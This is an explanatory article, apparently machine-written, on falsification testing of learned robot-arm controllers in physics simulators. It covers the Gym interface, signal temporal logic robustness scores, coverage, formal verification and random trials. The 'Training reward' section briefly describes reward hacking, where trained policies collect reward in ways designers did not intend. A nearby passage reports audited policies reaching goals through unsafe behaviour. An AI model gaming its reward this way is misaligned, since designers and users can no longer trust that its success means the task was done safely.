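# Falsification testing of learned robot-arm controllers in physics simulators

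## Learned robot controllers, physics simulators and falsification

Falsification testing checks a control system by searching for a situation in which the system breaks a stated requirement. An engineer runs the system in simulation and scores how close each run came to a violation, and an algorithm then uses those scores to pick the next situation. Researchers now apply the method to robot arms with learned controllers, which are control software whose behaviour comes from training a neural network rather than from hand-written control laws. They most often vary the initial configuration, which is the starting positions and orientations of the objects in the scene.

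In one benchmark task, a Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint arm common in research and industry, must insert a peg into a small hole in a pillar. The task is one of eight in a public benchmark for NVIDIA's robot simulator, Isaac Sim, which Zhou, Song and colleagues (2023) published in *Towards Building AI-CPS with NVIDIA Isaac Sim*. A run lasts 300 time steps, or five seconds at 60 steps a second. In *MORTAR*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) specify that the peg must be within 0.12 metres of the hole throughout the last second. The position of the hole changes from run to run, and the arm succeeds at most positions but fails at some. A position where it fails, together with the run it produces, is a counterexample.

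Failures are easy to find on this task. The benchmark's results page, *RQ2*, lists a success rate of 85 per cent over 100 random trials for one learned controller. On cube stacking, Wang and colleagues measured a success rate of 100 per cent for a controller trained with the same algorithm, so any failures would have to be found by a search.

### Three kinds of learned controller

The peg task uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning. During training, a neural network outputs actions in simulation and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The trained network, called the policy, receives the state of the arm and the object as plain numbers and outputs a command for each joint at every time step. The experiments repeatedly use two training algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and trust region policy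 optimisation (TRPO).

Control theory offers older alternatives to learned controllers. A PID controller corrects a joint according to the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change, while model predictive control uses an explicit model of the arm's motion to plan several moves ahead. Wang and colleagues note that a learned policy does not require solving the system's dynamics explicitly, which helps it adapt to complicated tasks. However, it is often hard to guarantee the safety of a learned policy through expert knowledge or mathematical analysis.

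Other systems use learning only for vision. A neural network locates the object in a camera image, and conventional control software moves the arm to it. *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (2024) tests two such industrial systems with a framework named MARTENS. A grasp can fail because the network located the object incorrectly or because the vision and control software are poorly integrated, so it makes sense to test the whole arm in simulation as well as the network on stored images.

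Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are the most recent type of learned controller. A VLA is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and a single model can attempt many tasks. *FATE-VLA* (2026) describes failure searches on four VLAs. A VLA's input space is far larger than a range of hole positions, because the objects, their arrangement, the lighting and the wording of the instruction can all change.

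### What a physics simulator computes

A physics simulator stores the scene as numbers, chiefly the angle and speed of every joint and the position, orientation and velocity of every loose object. It advances those numbers in small fixed increments of time. Simulators differ in the details, but one increment goes roughly like this. A motor model converts the controller's command into a torque at each joint. Collision detection lists the places where two shapes touch or overlap. A solver then computes the contact forces: enough push to stop the bodies passing through each other, plus friction, which in the usual model cannot exceed the push multiplied by a friction coefficient. Torques, gravity and contact forces, divided through by the masses, give an acceleration a for each moving part. With a time step Δt, speed v and position q, the update is

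v_new = v + a·Δt, and q_new = q + v_new·Δt.

If the controller needs images, a renderer uses the new positions to draw what each simulated camera would see. A vision network or a VLA needs these images, but the peg policy doesn't, because it gets positions directly from the simulator's state.

*ROBOGATE* (2026) is a failure-search system for a Panda in Isaac Sim. The physics advances 60 times a second and the controller issues commands 20 times a second, so an episode of the maximum length, 15 seconds, has 900 physics steps and 300 commands. Before each run, the system sets the object's size and friction coefficient and scatters obstacles within 0.3 metres of the centre of the workspace. It also varies the light between 200 and 2,000 lux, tilts the camera by up to five degrees, and switches between five table textures. A search can use any of these quantities as inputs, alongside the object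 positions.

Isaac Sim usually computes its physics with PhysX, an engine that can simulate thousands of copies of a scene at once because it runs on graphics processors. According to NVIDIA's technical report *Isaac Lab* (2025), PhysX handles jointed mechanisms, cloth and soft bodies, and has a collision method suited to the hollow, close-fitting shapes used in robotic assembly, such as a peg and its hole. A separate renderer produces the images by tracing rays of light.

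Other simulators are also widely used. The survey *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (Gao, Pagnucco and colleagues, 2026) compares Isaac Sim with MuJoCo, PyBullet and Gazebo, and describes those three as light and efficient, focused on rigid bodies, and lacking advanced rendering of their own. One of the survey's four authors works at NVIDIA, which is a reason to give its overall preference for Isaac Sim somewhat less weight, but the difference in rendering does matter for tests of camera-guided arms. All of these simulators approximate the physical world, so a miss in simulation doesn't establish that a real arm would miss at the same hole position.

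### The Gym interface

A test program needs to start a run and advance it without knowing how the simulator works inside. OpenAI Gym, a software library from 2016, became the usual way to do this. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the interface. An environment, which is the simulated task with its robot, offers two main operations. The `reset` operation puts the scene into an initial state and returns the first observation. The `step` operation, which is the only one that advances the simulation, takes one action and returns a new observation and a reward. The environment also declares which observations and actions are valid, so that a controller and a task can work together even if different people wrote them.

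The Gym interface lets one falsification program work with many simulators, which is why Zhou and colleagues designed theirs to accept Gym environments. In ordinary training, `reset` draws the initial state at random, but a falsification program has to choose that state itself. It also doesn't need the reward, a number meant for training, because it scores the recorded observations against the requirement instead.

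A tester has to know whether the environment might end a run early, because a requirement about the fifth second of a run can only be checked if the recording lasts five seconds. Towers and colleagues distinguish termination, where the task reaches a state that ends it (such as success or a dropped object), from truncation, where time runs out. The original Gym did not separate the two clearly.

Much of the published work uses software that has since changed. The Farama Foundation, a non-profit whose contributors had taken over maintaining Gym, announced that it would maintain Gymnasium from then on. Its current documentation, *An API standard for reinforcement learning*, describes Gymnasium as a maintained fork of Gym with a wrapper for old Gym environments. The *Gymnasium Release Notes* state that, since version 1.1, batches of environments running in parallel have three settings for automatic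 resets, one of which turns them off. This matters to testers because, with automatic resets on, the next run may begin from a random state rather than the one the search chose.

*Isaac Lab* describes NVIDIA's software of the same name as the "natural successor" to Isaac Gym, the company's earlier system for training robots on a single graphics processor. Isaac Lab runs on Isaac Sim. The eight benchmark tasks from 2023 use an older layer, the Omniverse Isaac Gym environments, so anyone repeating those experiments on current software must first port the tasks.

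### The falsification loop

With a simulator, a controller and an interface in place, the search proceeds as follows.

1. Choose an input from the permitted range, for instance a position for the hole.
2. Set the simulator to that input, let the controller act until the run ends, and record what happened.
3. Score the recording against the requirement. Most of the work on control systems writes requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time, and the resulting robustness score is negative when the run violates the requirement.
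4. Choose the next input. Random sampling ignores the earlier scores; other search methods use them to move towards inputs that should score lower.
5. Stop at the first violation, or when the simulation budget, the number of runs the search may use, is spent.

Falsification can be written as a minimisation problem. Let J(x) be the score of the run that starts from input x. The search tries to make J(x) small but doesn't need to find the minimum, because any x with J(x) below zero is a counterexample. In the falsification test on the eight benchmark tasks, each search was limited to 300 runs. For the peg task, that comes to at most 90,000 time steps, or 25 minutes of simulated time.

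The loop treats the controller as a black box, passing in inputs and observing outputs without inspecting the network. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) gives this as the reason black-box methods generally scale to large, complex systems. The same loop can therefore test a small policy or a VLA, though a VLA run takes more compute to simulate.

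Early work on falsification tested models of car and aircraft control systems, such as automatic transmissions and flight controllers. Researchers began using it widely with the release of two toolboxes for the MATLAB programming environment, Breach (2010) and S-TaLiRo (2011). Zhou and colleagues ran falsification in simulators where a physics engine computes the motion, including contacts, so the engineer doesn't have to supply a system model.

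### How falsification differs from proof and from benchmarking

Formal verification tries to prove that no permitted input leads to a violation. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with falsification, which can find faults but guarantees nothing when it finds none. A search may find no violation because the controller is sound, because the budget was too small, or because it tested the wrong region, and the result alone does not show which.

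Proof often requires a heavily simplified model. Model checking, a classical technique, reduces a system to a finite set of states and explores every possible execution, but the number of states can grow explosively. Manganaris and colleagues describe an early success from 2019 with a neural network flying a simulated quadrotor in two dimensions. That work assumed the quadrotor's dynamics were linear, whereas the dynamics of a peg that slides, sticks and jams against the rim of a hole are far from linear.

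Benchmarking measures a controller's average performance, usually by running it from random or preselected starting points and reporting the share of successes. *FATE-VLA* notes that VLAs are still evaluated largely by such rates. The 85 per cent for the peg task is also a success rate. With 100 trials, its margin of error is several points either way, so it is consistent with the 82 per cent that Wang and colleagues measured for their own PPO policy on the task.

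A success rate also depends heavily on the requirement used to define success. In a ball-balancing task from the same benchmark, Wang and colleagues cut the permitted distance between the ball and the tray's centre from 0.25 to 0.1 metres, and the PPO policy's success rate fell from 98 to 21 per cent. What the requirement covers matters too. *SafeManip* (2026), an audit of seven robot policies, describes runs that reached the goal through unsafe behaviour but would still count as successes in a success rate. A falsification search has the same problem, since it can only find violations of the requirement someone wrote down.

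Rare failures show most clearly why benchmarks and falsification searches give different answers. Suppose a controller fails at one starting position in a thousand. A benchmark of 100 random trials would miss the failures about nine times in ten. A search that draws 300 positions at random would find one about 26 per cent of the time, and falsification uses the scores to try to improve on that. But a single counterexample is not enough to tell whether the controller fails at one position in a thousand or one in ten.

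Researchers distinguish the falsification rate from the failure rate. The falsification rate is the share of repeated searches that find at least one counterexample within the budget, while the failure rate is the share of executed test runs that fail. If 24 of 30 searches find a counterexample, the falsification rate is 80 per cent, even if only a handful of the thousands of simulated runs failed. Neither rate is the chance of failure in use, because a guided search chooses inputs that are likely to cause failures.

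Corso and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat estimating the probability of failure as a separate task from falsification and from finding the most likely failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating this probability well also accomplishes the other two tasks. This is attractive, particularly because falsification methods tend to settle on a single failure and leave the rest of the input space unexplored. But it requires knowing how likely each input is in practice, while falsification needs only the permitted range. For the position of a part on a workbench, for example, there may be no data on how likely each value is.

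## Why conventional testing falls short for learned controllers

Engineers tested robot controllers long before falsification, mostly with methods designed for hand-written control software, which has readable rules and usually an equation behind them. A learned policy has neither, because its behaviour depends on a large set of trained weights. All conventional methods are therefore less effective on learned policies, some much less.

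### Code coverage

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during a set of tests. It is useful for a hand-written controller. For example, if no test runs the line that opens the gripper when the measured force passes a limit, the engineer knows the force limit is untested.

A policy network's code has almost no lines that run only for certain inputs. For every input, it multiplies the values by the weights, applies a simple function and passes the result to the next layer. An engineer could retrain the network to behave completely differently without changing this code.

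*DeepXplore* (2017) demonstrated the problem on 15 networks, including image classifiers, steering networks for cars and malware detectors. Ten random inputs ran every line of code for all of them. As a substitute, it proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. With the threshold at 0.75, ten inputs covered at most 34 per cent of the neurons in any network, and under 2 per cent in the three largest image classifiers.

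Neuron coverage is harder to maximise, but it still isn't a good guide to failures. In the same experiments, the complete test set for three PDF malware detectors reached 100 per cent neuron coverage, yet DeepXplore still found between 789 and 1,253 inputs per detector on which the detectors disagreed.

Later experiments checked whether test sets with higher coverage contain more failures. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes a small trial of a criterion modelled on MC/DC, a demanding form of code coverage used for aircraft software. Across 200 test sets of 1,000 images each, sets with a larger share of adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool the network, tended to have lower coverage (correlation −0.54). In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), coverage correlated positively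 with faults in only three of 30 configurations when it was measured by how unusual the neuron activations were.

Some evidence does favour coverage-driven testing. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) re-examined an earlier finding that it uncovers fewer defects than gradient-based testing, which uses the network's derivatives to move towards an error. They found that retraining with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that coverage-driven testing had uncovered. The two methods may therefore find different defects, in which case running both makes sense.

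More elaborate coverage criteria haven't settled the question. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) found that a leading criterion breaks two basic rules: adding a test should never lower coverage, and the order of the tests shouldn't affect it. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tried several criteria on language models built as transformers, an architecture increasingly used for robot policies too. Erroneous inputs added only 0.32 per cent more coverage than inputs with harmless noise, so most of the gain came from the inputs being new. The criteria were better at measuring how varied a test set was, tracking one kind of variety in 26 of 33 configurations and another in 30.

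Most of these results concern image classifiers and language models, which handle one input at a time. A controller acts hundreds of times in a run, and a failure can build up over many steps. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists a few criteria from FalsifAI, a falsification method, that take time into account.

### Control-theoretic guarantees

Control theory can sometimes guarantee behaviour from every starting point without a single test. Take one joint of an arm, ignoring gravity. Let q be its distance from the target angle, v its speed and m its inertia, and let the controller apply the torque u = −kq − cv, where k and c are positive constants. The joint then moves according to m·(dv/dt) = u. Now define an energy-like quantity

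V = ½mv² + ½kq².

Differentiating V and substituting the torque gives

dV/dt = v(−kq − cv) + kqv = −cv²,

which is never positive. V therefore never rises, and a joint released at rest can never swing further from its target than where it started. A function like V is called a Lyapunov function.

With a learned policy π in place of the formula, the same calculation gives dV/dt = v·π(q, v) + kqv. The guarantee would require proving that this is not positive for any q and v, which is hard to do algebraically from the policy's weights. It also depends on the equation of motion, which gains a contact force when a peg touches the rim of a hole. That force depends on the hole's exact position, so conventional controllers with guarantees tend to need precise information about the object. They also usually serve only one task. These two limits are much of the reason for using a learned controller.

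Researchers have tried to recover such guarantees by training a second network to serve as the Lyapunov function. Manganaris and colleagues explain that the training checks the required conditions only on a finite set of runs, so the function may violate them elsewhere. Some later work adds a solver that searches for violations. In their usual form, these functions address whether the system stays inside a safe region or eventually settles at a target. Handling a deadline, such as the last second of the peg task, requires additional methods.

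Learned controllers may also lack the explicit limits that engineers are used to inspecting. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) compared 31 traditional controllers with 31 AI-enabled ones in *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*. All were built in Simulink, MATLAB's block-diagram environment. Blocks that enforce limits, such as a cap on motor current, largely disappeared from the AI-enabled models, although the practitioners they surveyed expected to see them. The models came from open repositories and included vendor examples and competition benchmarks, so controllers in production may keep more of these blocks. Where a block is missing, an engineer must analyse the network or run it to learn whether the policy respects the limit.

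### Formal verification

Verification tools for learned controllers often work by propagating sets. A tool starts with a small box of initial states, calculates a new box that contains every state the system could reach one step later, and repeats this until the end of the run. If the boxes avoid the unsafe states and the last one lies inside the goal, the tool has proved the requirement for every state in the initial box. But each box also contains some states that the system can't reach, and this excess tends to grow from step to step. A box may overlap an unsafe region only because of this excess, so an overlap doesn't prove that the controller is unsafe.

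Manganaris and colleagues report that many current tools handle only feedforward networks, which pass signals straight from input to output, and only if they have shallow or moderate depth and simple activation functions. Researchers have mostly demonstrated set propagation on small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars, using highly accurate models without randomness. Work has only just begun on transformers and on policies that generate actions by diffusion, a method borrowed from image generation.

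In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared their new verification tool, CLIPPER, with five others on 12 problems from an annual competition. The systems had two to 12 state variables, the controllers had at most about 500 hidden neurons, and the runs lasted 10 to 50 time steps. The requirement held in eight of the problems, and CLIPPER proved this for six. No tool proved it for the other two, a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a spacecraft-docking problem with only four.

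A seven-joint arm stacking a single loose cube has 26 state variables, which change over a run of 300 steps. Each joint has an angle and a speed, and the cube adds 12 variables for its position, orientation and motion. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability traditionally solves an equation on a grid covering the state space, which would need 10⁵² points at 100 per variable. Neural approximations avoid the grid but weaken the guarantee. Contact also makes set propagation difficult, because the method requires equations of motion that it can bound, and a physics engine's contact calculations don't come in that form.

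Cameras make verification even harder. Akinwande and colleagues describe a braking system with just two state variables, distance and speed, in which a generative network replaces the camera. An earlier method divided the states into 10,000 cells and could neither prove nor falsify 38.7 per cent of them. CLIPPER's image experiments, which targeted those cells, took 120 hours of processing on a high-end graphics card.

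It is easier to verify the network without the arm. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams that entered tools for this kind of problem. Such a tool might prove that no input within a given range makes the network command an excessive torque, but that wouldn't prove that the peg ends up in the hole. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) names scalability and the limited range of properties that these tools can express as current challenges.

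### Falsification tools that expect a model

Falsification avoids most of these restrictions, but the older MATLAB tools weren't ready for robot arms in physics simulators. A later toolbox, PSY-TaLiRo, moved to Python in 2021, but Zhou and colleagues still group it with tools that need an accurate system model, such as a set of differential equations.

Engineers often already have such a model for a car's automatic transmission. For an arm pushing a peg against a rim, they would have to write the contact model themselves, or simplify the contacts and risk removing the failures they want to find. This seems to be a limitation of the software more than of the idea, since the falsification loop needs only recorded runs. It is less clear whether search methods that worked on transmissions would also work on contact-heavy tasks, and experiments are needed to find out.

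### Random trials

Random trials need neither a model nor access to the network. The tester draws N starting configurations, runs the controller from each one and counts the failures. Suppose the controller fails on a share p of configurations. A single run succeeds with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so all N runs succeed with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of seeing at least one failure is

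1 − (1 − p)^N.

At a failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 300 runs is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance is the 26 per cent mentioned earlier.

| Share of configurations that fail | 100 runs | 300 runs | 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

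A failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many runs to find. This isn't always a serious problem. For the peg task, 3,000 runs of five seconds each come to just over four hours of simulated time, and running them in parallel shortens the wait. Random testing can therefore compete with guided search when each run takes little compute. It is much less attractive for a VLA, or for failures at the bottom of the table.

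The same formula also gives a limit on the failure rate when every run succeeds. Setting (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives N·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/N. This is known as the rule of three. After N runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/N. Each success rate in *RQ2* comes from 100 trials. A perfect score over that many trials would still be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3 per cent, or up to 300 failures a day on a production line making 10,000 insertions daily.

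An average success rate also doesn't show where the failures are. Suppose the hole can appear anywhere in a square 20 centimetres wide, and the arm succeeds except when the hole is in one corner, 2 centimetres by 2, where it always fails. The corner is 1 per cent of the area, so the success rate is 99 per cent, and a batch of 100 random trials has about a 37 per cent chance of missing the corner. But if a customer's fixture always holds the part in that corner, the arm will fail every time. Retrying won't help much, though it might if the same number of failures were scattered evenly across the square.

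If the score falls gradually towards a cluster of failures, a guided search can follow it down to the cluster. If the score stays high right up to the cluster's edge, the search has no trend to follow and may do no better than random sampling.

### Training reward

A high training reward does not guarantee that a controller trained by reinforcement learning meets its requirements. The reward is usually summed over the whole run, while a requirement can depend on one part of it.

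Suppose the reward at each step of the peg task is minus the distance to the hole in metres. In one run the hole is close to the arm, and the peg hovers 0.13 metres away for all 300 steps, for a total reward of −39. In a second run the hole is further from the arm. The peg averages 0.5 metres away for the first 100 steps and then stays within 0.02 metres for the remaining 200, for a total of about −54. The hovering run has the better reward, but only the second run meets the requirement to be within 0.12 metres throughout the last second.

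Averaging across runs can also hide rare failures. For example, a policy that earns −20 in 99 runs out of 100 and fails badly in the other, earning −90, averages −20.7. A slower policy that earns −21 in every run and never fails has a lower average, so training would favour the policy that sometimes fails.

Policies can also collect reward in ways the designer didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Manganaris and colleagues list it among the reasons reward functions alone haven't produced trustworthy robots. As a partial remedy, they describe using the robustness score of the whole run as the reward. This would penalise the hovering peg, but the training algorithm would still maximise an average, and a rare failure would barely lower it. Similarly, controllers trained to imitate human demonstrations can fit the demonstrations closely and still fail in situations the demonstrations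 didn't include.

### What conventional tests still offer

Conventional tests are still useful, because a learned policy sits inside ordinary software that reads sensors, converts units and sends commands. In the Simulink models that Yusuf and Gaaloul studied, the blocks that organise a controller into subsystems and connect them made up 68 to 72 per cent of its structure, whether or not the control law was learned. Swapping two joints, or passing an angle in degrees to a network that expects radians, will make a good policy fail. A simple integration test can catch either mistake in seconds, so it would be wasteful to spend simulation time finding them.

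Random trials also let a tester estimate the failure rate, which a guided search can't do. If a tester draws 1,000 configurations in the proportions expected in use and 20 fail, the failure rate is about 2 per cent, plus or minus roughly one percentage point.

Random and guided searches also differ in what a tester can conclude when they find no failures. After 300 random runs without a failure, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 1 per cent. The rule doesn't apply to 300 guided runs, since the search may have spent 250 of them in one unpromising area. A tester who wants both kinds of evidence could reserve 100 runs for random sampling, which would give a limit of 3 per cent if they all succeeded, and use the other 200 for the guided search.

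A guided search that finds no failure can still be some evidence that a controller is sound, if the method's past success rate on faulty controllers is known. Suppose that rate is 80 per cent, and a tester initially thinks the new controller is as likely to be faulty as sound. A faulty controller would pass the search one time in five and a sound one would always pass, so an unsuccessful search lowers the chance of a fault from 50 to about 17 per cent. This estimate depends heavily on the new controller's faults being as easy to find as those in the earlier controllers, which is hard to check.

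To turn successful runs into a proof, the tester would need to know how quickly the robustness score can change between them. Manganaris and colleagues describe a method that samples the starting states densely and estimates a limit on this rate of change, known as a Lipschitz constant. If moving the hole by one centimetre can never change the score by more than two centimetres, then a run with a score of five centimetres shows that the controller also succeeds at every hole position within 2.5 centimetres. But contact makes such limits hard to trust, because a peg that slides into the hole from one position may jam against the rim from another a millimetre away.

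## Turning a safety requirement into a score

A falsification program can only test a requirement that it can evaluate from a recorded run. "Insert the peg without pushing too hard" can't be evaluated this way because it sets no distance, force or deadline. To write the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), the engineer has to specify these values. A fixed set of rules then computes a robustness score for any run.

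### Predicates and time windows

A signal is a quantity recorded over a run, such as the distance d from the peg to the hole in metres, or the contact force f in newtons. The simplest STL formula is a predicate, a comparison such as d < 0.01 that is true or false at each instant. Engineers combine predicates with "and", "or" and "not", and add three operators for time:

- □[a,b] φ ("always"): φ holds at every instant from a to b seconds from now.
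- ◇[a,b] φ ("eventually"): φ holds at some instant in that window.
- φ U[a,b] ψ ("until"): ψ becomes true at some instant in the window, and φ holds up to then.

Here φ and ψ stand for any formulas, and an operator without a window covers the rest of the run. The benchmark requires the peg to stay within 0.12 metres of the hole throughout the last second of a five-second run, which is written □[4,5](d < 0.12), where d is the distance between the peg and the hole. The formula (g > 2) U (d < 0.01) requires the gripper to hold the peg with a force g of more than 2 newtons until the peg is in place.

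Operators can be nested, and their order matters. ◇□[0,1](d < 0.01) requires the peg to arrive at some point and then stay for a second. □◇[0,1](d < 0.01) only requires that the peg is never away for longer than a second, so a peg that bounces in and out could pass. Formulas used in practice can be harder to read. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest for falsification tools in which one requirement for a line of five cars is □[0,65]◇[0,30]□[0,5](y₅ − y₄ ≥ 8). This means that from any time in the first 65 seconds, a five-second stretch with a gap of at least 8 between two of the cars must begin within the next 30 seconds.

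*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) reports that most industrial requirements have the form "whenever A happens, B must follow", or □(A → B). For example, an engineer might require a robot arm to slow to below 5 centimetres a second within 0.2 seconds whenever the contact force exceeds 5 newtons. If f is the force in newtons and v is the arm's speed in metres per second, this requirement is □(f > 5 → ◇[0,0.2](v < 0.05)). STL treats A → B as "not A, or B".

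### The robustness rules

The robustness score replaces true and false with a margin. It follows the structure of the formula, starting from the predicates:

| Formula | Score at time t |
|---|---|
| x < c | c − x(t) |
| x > c | x(t) − c |
| not φ | minus the score of φ |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two scores |
| □[a,b] φ | the minimum score of φ from t + a to t + b |
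| ◇[a,b] φ | the maximum score of φ from t + a to t + b |

"And" takes the minimum of its parts' scores because both parts have to hold. "Always" takes the minimum over time because, like a long "and", it requires the condition to hold at every moment. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum because one success is enough.

The score of φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") at time t is the largest value given by any instant t₁ in the window. The value at t₁ is the smaller of ψ's score at t₁ and φ's lowest score from t to t₁.

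The score of a run is the score of the whole formula at time zero. A positive score means the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means it violates it. A score of zero can mean either. For example, when d is exactly 0.01, the predicate d < 0.01 is false and d ≤ 0.01 is true, but both score zero.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour. Temporal-logic scoring appears most often among the surveyed rule-based methods that read the whole run. The paper notes that the calculation is the same whether the run is recorded, simulated or predicted by a trained model.

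### Scoring a peg insertion

Suppose the peg must at some time come within 0.01 metres of the hole, and the contact force must always stay below 20 newtons:

◇(d < 0.01) and □(f < 20).

In one run, the distances at four successive instants are 0.20, 0.08, 0.013 and 0.018 metres, and the force peaks at 14 newtons. The distance margins, 0.01 − d, are −0.19, −0.07, −0.003 and −0.008. "Eventually" takes the largest, −0.003. "Always" takes the smallest force margin, which is 20 − 14 = +6. The whole formula then scores

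min(−0.003, +6) = −0.003.

The run is a counterexample, because the peg stopped 3 millimetres short of the required distance. The force was never close to its limit.

In a second run the peg gets within 0.004 metres, and the force again peaks at 14 newtons. The distance part is now +0.006 and the total is min(+0.006, +6) = +0.006, so the run passes. The total would be the same if the force peaked at 2 newtons or 19.9 newtons. The distance part can never exceed 0.01, since a distance can't be negative, so the force affects the score only if it peaks above 19.99 newtons. A search guided by this score will therefore favour runs where the peg misses, because the score barely reflects how close a run is to the force limit.

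### The scale problem

Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini call this the scale problem. Their example is a car whose speed must exceed 20 whenever the engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions a minute. The engine margin can run into the thousands while the speed margin is in the tens, so one can hide the other. Counting revolutions per hour would turn the 4,000 into 240,000 and make the problem worse. The peg example also depends on units. With distance in millimetres, the second run scores +6 for distance and +6 for force, although the run itself hasn't changed.

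The simplest remedy is normalisation, dividing each margin by a typical size for that quantity. If the engineer divides by the limits, the second run scores 0.006/0.01 = 0.6 for distance and 6/20 = 0.3 for force. The overall score is the lower of the two, so it is now set by force, at 0.3. Dividing by a positive number never changes a sign, so the verdict on each run stays the same.

The divisor is still a judgement call. With these divisors, a peg that never gets closer than 0.20 metres scores −19, and the force would have to reach 400 newtons to get the same score. An engineer could instead divide by the range of values seen in trial runs, but one rare spike in the contact force would widen that range.

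Another remedy is to score one part of the requirement at a time. This works when the parts are joined by "and", because violating either part violates the whole requirement. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini use a bandit algorithm to choose which part to score. The algorithm tracks how far the search has lowered each part's score relative to that part's earlier scores, so the units largely cancel out. In their experiments, changing the units made almost no difference, and the method beat the Breach toolbox on existing benchmarks. Requirements joined by "or" are more complicated, because both parts have to fail at the same instant.

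*Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a further reason to separate the parts. If one part is easy to violate, a search on the combined formula tends to find that violation repeatedly and miss the others. The paper's tool, Synthify, usually works on the part that looks most promising and occasionally picks one at random. On eight control systems, it found violations of 137.7 per cent more sub-requirements than PSY-TaLiRo did. Synthify also replaces the neural controller during the search with an approximation that takes less compute, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from separating the parts. Other tools, such as ForeSee, use the formula's structure differently. The peg requirement has only two parts, so an engineer could simply run a separate search of 150 runs for each.

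Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, tested replacing the minimum and maximum with additive rules, which let several parts contribute to the total. Which rules worked better depended on both the system and the requirement. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini doubt that any fixed rule of this kind can remove the scale problem.

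### Jumps, flat regions and local minima

Even with sensible units, the score can be a poor guide for the search. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes that nested minimums and maximums, together with a complex simulator, generally make the score non-smooth and non-convex, so it can have kinks and several local minima. This is why most falsification tools use search methods that don't need derivatives.

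Contact makes the score change abruptly. If a one-millimetre shift of the hole makes the peg jam 0.03 metres away, the distance part drops from +0.006 to −0.02, and this drop may not be predictable from the scores on the good side of it. The force requirement □(f < 20) causes a different problem because its score depends only on the worst instant of the run. A collision may last only a few time steps, and a slight change in speed or angle can alter the peak force considerably, so two nearly identical runs can score quite differently.

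"Eventually" tends to leave flat regions in the score. In almost every successful insertion the peg ends up at the hole with d close to zero, so the distance part is close to its ceiling of 0.01, whether the peg slid straight in or scraped around the rim for four seconds first. The second run was probably closer to failing, but the distance part doesn't steer the search toward runs like it. Some versions of robustness measure time as well as distance, for instance how long before the deadline the event happened. These would separate the two runs, provided the requirement has a deadline.

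The third difficulty is that a search can get stuck in a local minimum. For example, the score might dip to +0.002 when the hole is at the far left of the workspace and to −0.02 at the far right, with higher scores between. A search that starts on the left and accepts only lower scores will settle at +0.002 and miss the failure on the right.

Some evidence suggests that learned controllers make this worse. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, varied two physical parameters of each of several simulated systems, such as a pole balanced on a cart, and mapped the lowest score they could find at each point of a 20-by-20 grid. The score often fell smoothly from safe to unsafe conditions with traditional controllers, but changed more abruptly with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. For one that regulated a water tank, the score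 dropped suddenly from positive to negative at a certain inflow rate. There were exceptions, such as a PID controller on the cart that also had a flat safe region with a sharp edge, and the guided search did poorly there. None of the systems was a robot arm, and the researchers say their observations need further checking.

### Pass/fail labels, rewards and hand-made scores

A pass/fail label avoids the scale problem and is enough to count failures. But it can't guide a search until the first failure is found, because every successful run gets the same label. Wan and colleagues argue that one label is not enough for robots, whose behaviour can differ in progress, safety and quality. They describe goal checks in two common simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and CALVIN, that use only the final state. Such a check would pass a run in which the arm forced a peg into the hole with 40 newtons. Labels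 and scores are equally unreliable if the success checker misreads the simulator's state.

Some requirements are close to pass/fail. To make their tasks stricter, Wang and colleagues halved the tolerance for cube stacking from 0.024 to 0.012 metres, but they saw no point in tightening the distance for peg insertion, because the peg is either in the hole or not. Distance is only a proxy for insertion, and a lower score doesn't always mean a worse insertion.

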